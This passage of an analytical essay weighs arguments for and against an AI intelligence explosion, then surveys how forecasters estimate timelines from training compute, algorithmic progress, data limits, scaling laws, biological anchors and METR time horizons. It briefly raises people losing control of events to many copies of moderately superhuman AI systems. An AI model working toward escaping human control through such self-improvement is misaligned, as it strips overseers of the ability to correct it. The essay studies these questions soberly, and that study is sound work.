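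A more useful disagreement in the same discussion is about how long the growth has to last. One commenter asks why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough, since the break in history comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents. Someone defending the paper replies that if growth accelerates but soon stops, it is like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to crossing an event horizon.

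Both are right about different claims. Chalmers's comparison with mice depends on growth continuing through a vast range. But people could lose control of events to systems only moderately more capable than themselves, particularly if there were millions of copies. Objections to indefinite growth do little to rule that out.

Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in a working paper also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The published version calls them "undersupported", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

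### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. In the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Economists have found that research productivity in semiconductors also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

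Thorstad accepts that AI systems might handle large stocks of knowledge better than people, but they would still be left with the harder discoveries because the easy ones have already been made. Even a small decline in productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

Proponents reply that rising difficulty slows progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability takes one and a half times as much research as the last, but also doubles the research that AI systems do in a month. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and progress accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find. If each doubling took three times as much research as the last, progress would slow.

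We cannot tell from Thorstad's drug and crop figures which case applies to AI, because neither field has the feedback that the argument is about. A new medicine or a better variety of wheat does not do the research that produces the next one. The figures do show that ideas get harder to find and that this difficulty can grow quickly. Smith summarizes the dispute as whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

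### Bottlenecks and physical limits

An AI system might become very good at most parts of research without speeding up all of them. Thorstad uses a standard example from computing. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and the remaining tenth cannot, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. He expects some parts of AI development to be hard to speed up. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient.

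This is a good argument against an overnight explosion but a poor one against a large acceleration, because research that ran ten times faster would still complete a decade's work in a year. The limit depends on how much of the process cannot be sped up, and the one-tenth figure is only an illustration. Researchers can also work around a bottleneck such as slow experiments by choosing experiments more carefully, or by testing an idea on a smaller model before paying for a large one.

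People may be part of the remaining bottleneck. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this case in a note about an Anthropic chart showing how much of the company's research is led by AI. He argues that delegating tasks is different from automating them, that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that automating a whole process need not produce faster progress or self-improvement. He expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise but essential.

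He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and they ship products only moderately faster. He also worries that researchers who use the same few AI models will converge on the same ideas, so that each person produces more but the field advances no faster.

The precedent is fair evidence about the present, but the argument from it assumes that humans will keep doing the work between tasks. Patel expects AI to take over that work, because AI has improved fastest where it can check answers and practise thousands of times, and he thinks much of AI research allows this. Narayanan does not rule out a closed loop either, and suggests that regulating it would be better than limiting computing power.

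Thorstad's objection from physics is the least disputed but also the least decisive. Shrinking transistors has become difficult because dense circuits overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Thorstad writes that any process of improvement will "eventually" meet such limits. But an intelligence explosion could take AI far beyond human level before reaching those limits, unless human intelligence is close to the maximum, and he gives no reason to think it is. The software loop that Forethought describes also doesn't need better chips, at least at first.

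### What it means for intelligence to double

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he reasonably doubts. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in each field.

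If that holds in general, exponential growth in intelligence would require inputs to grow faster than exponentially. Kelly had drawn a similar conclusion from Kurzweil's reply to him.

But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, and an 800-point lead means it is a hundred times. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the ratio of the player's expected score to a fixed opponent's. Nothing about chess makes either scale the true measure of skill, so a writer can describe the same data as linear or exponential.

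Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially. The time horizon is now an obvious candidate. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The philosopher Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the horizon for certain software tasks has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. This meets the challenge as Thorstad worded it, but it doesn't show that a system with twice the horizon is twice as intelligent or twice as good at designing its successor. Developers were also increasing their inputs exponentially throughout this period.

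The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. His argument requires only that models can be ranked. The proportionality thesis requires more, because a ranking cannot establish whether one gain is proportionate to another. A defender of the explosion has to base the argument on something with meaningful ratios, such as the amount of useful research a system does per month.

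### One laboratory or the whole economy

Good defined his machine by comparing it with any single person, but many people work together to design an advanced machine. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar argument against Yudkowsky in a long debate in 2008. He argued that innovation consists mostly of many small improvements, which firms sell, copy and leak to one another. A system cleverer than any engineer would still be one contributor among many. To get far ahead of everyone else, it would have to improve faster alone than the rest of the world does by exchanging improvements.

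Hanson therefore expects machine intelligence to speed up the whole economy instead of putting one project far ahead. He still expects rapid change. He reads history as a series of growth modes, from foraging to farming to industry, each much faster than the last, and has suggested that the next one might double the world economy in weeks or months, compared with about fifteen years at present.

The best reply is that software can be copied. A company with one system that matches a good researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, and Patel estimates that each would do roughly fifty times as much work in a week as a person. Enough copies could rival the rest of the field. But if competitors have similar systems, or get them a few months later, Hanson's account still looks right. His objection mainly concerns who ends up ahead, since an intelligence explosion could also be spread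 across several companies.

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor doubt that the wider economy would move so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to take decades. After a method is invented, developers still have to build useful products with it, and people and institutions have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories around them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

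I find this convincing about hospitals but much less so about AI companies, because a company that builds a better research assistant can start using it the same day without persuading a regulator or customer. Slow adoption elsewhere would still matter if the loop came to depend on outside revenue, electricity and chips. The essay gives a reason to expect a gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and what it changes outside, but not much reason to rule out rapid progress inside the laboratory.

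### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, rejects the argument on historical evidence. He finds "exactly zero instances" of what Good's paper describes in the sixty years since it appeared. By his account, self-improvement experiments have produced modest gains that levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers devised every major new architecture between 2023 and 2025.

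The absence of an explosion is strong evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now, including Good's, whose deadline passed in 2000. It is much weaker evidence against his argument, which concerns what would happen once a machine surpassed people at designing machines. No such machine existed during those sixty years, so nobody has been able to test the conditional part of the argument.

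One of El Louadi's two graphs shows smooth progress from 2012 to 2025, with no sign of acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth in training compute rather than from measured performance, using a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The line would be smooth however much AI was helping with research, because the calculation doesn't include that help.

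His other graph compares rising research spending, from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, with shrinking annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Those gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit, regardless of how much the models were improving.

He is right that rising costs are not what we should expect if self-improvement is effortless. But they are compatible with the version of the argument in which research effort rises faster than difficulty. His evidence also ends in November 2025. A year later, according to Williams, the research organisation METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. People were still involved and this was not an intelligence explosion, but partial self-improvement can no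 longer be described as unobserved.

### Right in direction, or the wrong question

Williams accepts much of the case for rapid progress but is sceptical of its conclusions. He describes a package of three views: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each is a claim about the direction, speed and scale of change, and he argues that the best objections are to the speed and scale. Self-improvement may be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and the transformation more gradual than proponents expect.

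Williams doesn't think any of these objections is decisive, and concludes that sceptics should take seriously the possibility that they are wrong. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, a conversation with Mounk, he predicts a technological revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution and much faster, with enormous uncertainty about how it will unfold.

The distinction is useful because it fits what Good's reasoning can show. The claim that each machine will be better than the last is about direction, and the proportionality thesis is about speed. But a forecast that is right only about direction is easy to make. "AI will do more and more AI research" would be true whether the process took three years or eighty, and companies and governments would need very different plans in each case.

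Smith thinks people should spend less time arguing about the explosion. He thinks that if some level of capability would set one off, AI will reach it, because he does not believe governments could stop progress completely. Halving the speed of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He also doubts that safety research could keep up once an explosion started. Ordinary progress has already been startling. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems no mathematician could solve, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion.

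His last point is the best. If current trends alone produce systems better than people in most fields within a few years, as he expects, then much of what people fear or hope for does not depend on an explosion. His first point is less secure, because a threshold exists only if feedback becomes strong enough at some level of capability. If difficulty always rises faster than AI's contribution, there is no threshold. The value of a delay of two or five years also depends on what people could do with it. Forecasters can hardly avoid the question in any case, because a model with a strong feedback loop gives different dates from a model without one.

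### What is left to measure

Taken alone, the argument supports a conditional: if AI systems become able to do the work of improving AI, and each improvement increases that ability by enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next, progress will accelerate until something limits it. The objections show where "enough" needs a number. To apply the conditional to real AI development, someone would have to measure:

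- how much useful AI research the systems do now, and how that amount changes as they become more capable
- how much more research each successive improvement requires
- what share of the work still waits for people, experiments or hardware
- how far AI could improve with the chips that already exist
- how long one round of improvement takes.

Even good estimates could leave the date very uncertain. If the first doubling of capability in a loop lasts two years and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, all the doublings together take eight years. If each takes nine-tenths as long, the total is twenty years. If each takes a tenth longer than the last, progress slows and there is no explosion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, likewise warns that small changes in acceleration can greatly change when events happen. The calculation also starts only once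 AI is doing the research, and neither Good's premises nor Chalmers's include a date for that.

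## Forecasting from compute, data and algorithmic progress

Forecasters who want a date usually start from the inputs to AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs that drive progress in the most advanced models: compute, better algorithms and data. A forecaster measures how fast these have grown, combines them into a figure for effective compute, and extrapolates it to a future year. To get a date, the forecaster also needs a threshold, which is the amount of effective compute at which the predicted event should happen.

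### Estimating and fitting training compute

Companies rarely publish how many operations they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate the number. The simplest method counts the arithmetic. A language model has N parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from D tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again. This gives about six operations per parameter per token, an approximation that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use in *Algorithmic progress in language models*:

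C ≈ 6ND

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

If a company keeps N and D secret, an analyst can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the share of the top speed the chips achieve in practice. For example, 100,000 chips with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running for 90 days at 40% of that speed, perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Any of these numbers may be a guess, but compute has grown so fast that an error of a factor of two moves a model only about six months along the trend.

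Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of over 3,000 models, plots the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the growth per year. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI got different rates for different sets of models:

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times | 3.7 to 4.6 |
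| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times | 3.1 to 7.3 |

Epoch AI summarises these estimates as growth in training compute of four to five times a year. The 9.5-fold rate for language models shows how extrapolating from a young field can mislead. Language models started small and grew quickly until about 2020, when they matched the largest models elsewhere in AI, and then grew at the general rate. The estimates also depend on which models analysts leave out. The 4.2-fold rate excludes two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and including them lowers it to 3.3.

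Epoch AI used the same data to compare exponential growth with the hyperbolic growth in the singularity argument, resampling the data 1,000 times and fitting both curves each time. For notable models, the hyperbolic curve fit better in 24% of the samples. For the ten largest models, the hyperbolic curve never did, and an exponential whose growth rate fell around 2018 always fit better than one with a constant rate. So compute up to 2024 was not growing hyperbolically, although Epoch AI could not rule out some acceleration among notable models. This is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because AI was not yet doing much of the work of improving AI.

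As a check, Epoch AI extended the trend from GPT-3 to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Growth of four times a year gives 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and growth of five times gives 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, while Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This check is easier to pass because GPT-4 was in the data used to estimate the growth rates. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI gets growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest. Those rates put the largest model of March 2023 between about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. GPT-4 still falls inside this range, but the upper end is nearly nine times the lower end after less than three years of extrapolation.

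Most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and the rest came from cheaper computation. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

### What outsiders can see after 2024

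Public data on training compute are sparse after 2024. In July 2026 the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew by a factor of about 4.3 a year, in line with the trend. If the trend had continued, somebody would have used over 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by July 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether nobody did or a company did and kept the details to itself.

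Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) now also estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Total capacity is a poor substitute for training compute, however, because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If that share changes, training compute and total capacity will grow at different rates.

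### Scaling laws

Scaling laws connect a language model's training compute to one measure of its performance, called loss. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the token that comes next a probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute, C, rises. Loss was roughly proportional to C<sup>−0.05</sup>, so ten times the compute lowered it by about 11%.

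Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted a formula that separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain for a model of unlimited size with unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The other terms shrink as N and D grow. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to trade model size against data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, and tested this by building a model called Chinchilla and comparing it with DeepMind's earlier Gopher.

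| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.94 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but did better on most tests, scoring more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU. The formula gives a difference in loss of 0.05, but it doesn't predict MMLU scores or whether a model can fix a bug or plan an experiment. Forecasters have to estimate the link to these capabilities separately, for instance by comparing compute with the time horizon or the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

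Two OpenAI models from 2025 illustrate the gap between loss and ability. Many people found GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

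The scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, so none of this contradicts them. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, which trains the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, a large part of post-training, remain mostly unpublished. The older formulas still describe pre-training well, but forecasters who rely on them leave out a growing share of the work.

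### Inferring algorithmic progress

Analysts cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from improvement that extra compute does not explain. One way is to fix a level of performance, find the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Another is to fit an equation that relates performance to compute and time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mainly used the second method, with data ending in 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly a factor of three a year.

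Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, included post-training by using the time horizon as their measure of performance. They worked out how fast compute would have had to grow to explain the rise in time horizons on its own, then subtracted the growth that actually took place:

algorithmic growth = (growth in time horizon ÷ response of time horizon to compute) − growth in compute

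The estimated growth rate is 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, or a factor of 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval for the factor from about 2 to 37. The paper estimated the response to compute from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and warned that this response might not hold for others.

Estimates of algorithmic progress based on newer models are often higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated about 6× a year with their main method and 10× or 20× with alternatives. Aaron Scher's post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), used models from 2023 to 2025 and found 16× to 60×. After reviewing the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80%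 interval from 2× to 50×. He cautions that this guess is rough and could easily change.

Small samples explain part of the spread. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 240 million, over a year. Analysts can discard a result that absurd, but the same noise affects results that look reasonable. Ho's 2024 study fitted an equation, but he concedes that it treated all companies as having equally good algorithms at any given date, and that correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower.

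Scher's high figures also measure how quickly developers can match a level of performance that somebody has already reached. One way to match it is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. An analyst who counts only the smaller model's compute will see a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but distillation doesn't help a company go beyond the best existing model. A rate of 60 may be right for how fast competitors catch up, but it would badly overstate progress at the frontier.

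Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had implied a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of those years from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that the innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold, which would put the total below 100-fold.

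They attribute most of the gap to scale. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the pattern continues to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the total gain from all innovations exceeds a factor of 20,000. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer makes up 72% of that gain, and the change in proportions that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended most of the rest.

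This is the best evidence about where the gains came from, but it relies on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, five orders of magnitude short of the scale that matters. The experiments also left out post-training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, small models | 1.5 times | |
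| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, frontier scale | 2.2 to 2.5 times | |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, to 2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Ho | All stages, best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | |

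If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, a forecaster can't project algorithms and compute separately. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which A is the level of algorithms, T is training compute, and capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If researchers then raise A to a million while T stays at 100, capability is still 10,000, because the better algorithms add nothing until training compute also increases.

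The real dependence is surely weaker. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for different ones. Nobody has tested this, and we can't tell from the history because compute rose throughout.

### Running out of text

Under Hoffmann's formula, data should grow as fast as model size, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for the possibility of training models on the same text several times. They expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

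A rough calculation gives a date in the same range. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. If compute grows 4.5 times a year and developers split the increase equally between model size and data, data grows by the square root of 4.5, or about 2.1 times a year. At that rate, developers would use twenty times as much text four years later, in 2028. Those who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would reach that amount sooner.

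Running out of new public text would not stop progress, because developers can also use synthetic data and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The model's own attempts serve as data, but somebody has to supply practice environments, which contain the tasks and a reliable way of checking the answers. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments.

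Beren Millidge goes further in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that better data accounts for most of what analysts record as better algorithms. Older models learned from unfiltered web pages, while newer ones learn from text that developers have chosen or generated to teach skills people want. He also notes that the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each have revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI companies as far as he can tell.

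Ho finds this explanation persuasive but incomplete. Better data would explain why models improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. But some studies that tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress. It is also unclear how long the gains can last. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while developers can keep making post-training data and might automate the work.

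Forecasters have no good separate trend for data because companies publish almost nothing about how much they spend on it. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore include improvements in data, and a forecast that extends such an estimate assumes that data will keep improving at the same rate.

### Four years of effective compute

Two reasonable sets of growth rates give very different forecasts. A cautious forecaster might assume that training compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 2.5x, so effective compute grows 10x a year. A forecaster at the high end might assume 5x and 10x, which gives 50x a year.

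| Growth over four years | Cautious | High |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 | 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5<sup>4</sup> ≈ 39 | 10<sup>4</sup> = 10,000 |
| Effective compute | 10,000 | 6.25 million |

The forecasts differ by a factor of 625. Most of the difference comes from algorithms, which contribute a factor of 256 and which analysts measure badly. Compute, which they measure fairly well, contributes a factor of only 2.4, so better data on chips and power would do little to narrow the range.

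The results reveal little about ability, even when converted to loss with Hoffmann's formula. Chinchilla's loss is 1.94. Multiplying its N and D by 100 each uses 10,000 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.75, while multiplying each by 2,500 uses 6.25 million times the compute and lowers it to 1.71. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to and treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Even so, a 625-fold disagreement about effective compute becomes a difference of only 0.04 in loss. We can't tell from the formula whether that difference is trivial or separates a useful assistant from a machine that can replace its developers.

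### Time, chips, money and power

Developers can't keep multiplying training compute by four or five every year indefinitely. About a third of the growth since 2020 came from longer training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, but runs are nearly as long as they are likely to get, since runs much longer than a year look unlikely. A company that starts a very long run commits itself to chips and methods that others will improve on before the run ends. If run length stopped increasing and no other source of growth made up the difference, growth would fall from 4.8 times a year to about 2.8.

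The largest developers' use of chips is growing faster than the supply because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that new AI computing capacity rose about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. It estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the operational supply at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 40% in two and a half years and 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the chip industry.

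Speeding up the whole industry would be expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. It calculates that once the leading developers have used up their room to expand, fourfold annual growth would require spending to more than double each year, even with better chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Companies are already near the limit of what they can fund from their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

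Electricity use leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If capacity tripled every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to average US electricity consumption. Local opposition also makes expansion harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

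These limits need not stop growth before 2030. In 2024 Epoch AI judged that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be feasible by then, which is 400 times Grok 4's compute. Training compute would have to grow 3.8 times a year to reach that level by the start of 2030, or 3 times a year to reach it by the end of 2030. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year. But in a newer analysis, Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute at the frontier is "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". It expects growth to slow rather than stop, because flat spending would still add chips every year and the chips would still improve.

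A slowdown in compute growth would matter more if algorithmic progress depends on scale. In the cautious example above, cutting compute growth from 4 times a year to 2 reduces the growth in effective compute over four years from 10,000-fold to 625-fold. If algorithmic progress also falls, to the 1.5 times a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, the growth is 81-fold.

### Biological anchors and the missing threshold

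To get from effective compute to the arrival date of some kind of AI, a forecaster has to decide how much that AI would take. If the largest model today has effective compute E, the threshold is F and growth is g times a year, the wait in years is:

log(F/E) / log(g)

The trend supplies E and g but does not supply F.

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate F from biology to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Her "biological anchors" are guesses at the compute needed to train such an AI, based on comparisons with living things. The main comparison is with the human brain, and its versions differ in whether the AI would have to learn tasks that take seconds or years. The highest anchor is the computation in the brains of all animals over the whole of evolution, more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations.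 She weighted the anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. She then combined the result with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and got a date in the 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that the main error in Cotra's forecast was the growth rate of effective compute. He draws on John Crox's review, which compared the forecast with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, but it grew 10.7 times a year. Nearly all of the difference came from algorithms, where she assumed gains of about 30% a year and the later estimate was 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. She assumed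 slower progress for transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

The forecast depends heavily on both the growth rate and the threshold. The table starts from GPT-3's roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2020 and holds each growth rate constant, which makes it much simpler than Cotra's model.

| Assumed threshold | Date at 3.6 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
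|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 2033 | 2027 |
| 10<sup>35</sup> | 2042 | 2032 |
| 10<sup>40</sup> | 2051 | 2037 |

Alexander thinks the choice of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that learns tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the answer. The average is therefore close to that anchor, but the anchor could still be wrong, since nobody has established that the compute needed to train an AI is related to the compute a brain uses. Yudkowsky rejected the anchors largely for this reason, and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that this has not happened so far and that progress has remained smooth enough to measure in effective compute. His reply supports Cotra's method of tracking the inputs more than it supports her value for F.

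When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into a 2023 revision of the model, which included some self-improvement, the forecast moved from 2043 to 2030 with no change to the anchors. If the real threshold is a thousand times higher than the model assumes, reaching it takes about three years longer at a growth rate of 10.7 times a year. If current methods cannot produce transformative AI at any scale, F has no value and the formula cannot be applied.

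## Forecasting from measured capabilities

Forecasters can avoid needing the missing threshold by measuring what AI systems do and extending those measurements, but few measures stay useful long enough to show a trend. Models tend to master a new benchmark soon after its release, and researchers then write a harder test with a different scale. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later models, because tests hard enough to challenge them don't exist yet.

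METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index each put several years of models on one scale.

### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's method begins by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combines three sets of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled person a second and the longest take many hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.

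An AI agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) then attempts every task about six times, and a program scores each attempt. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to the results. The curve relates the probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

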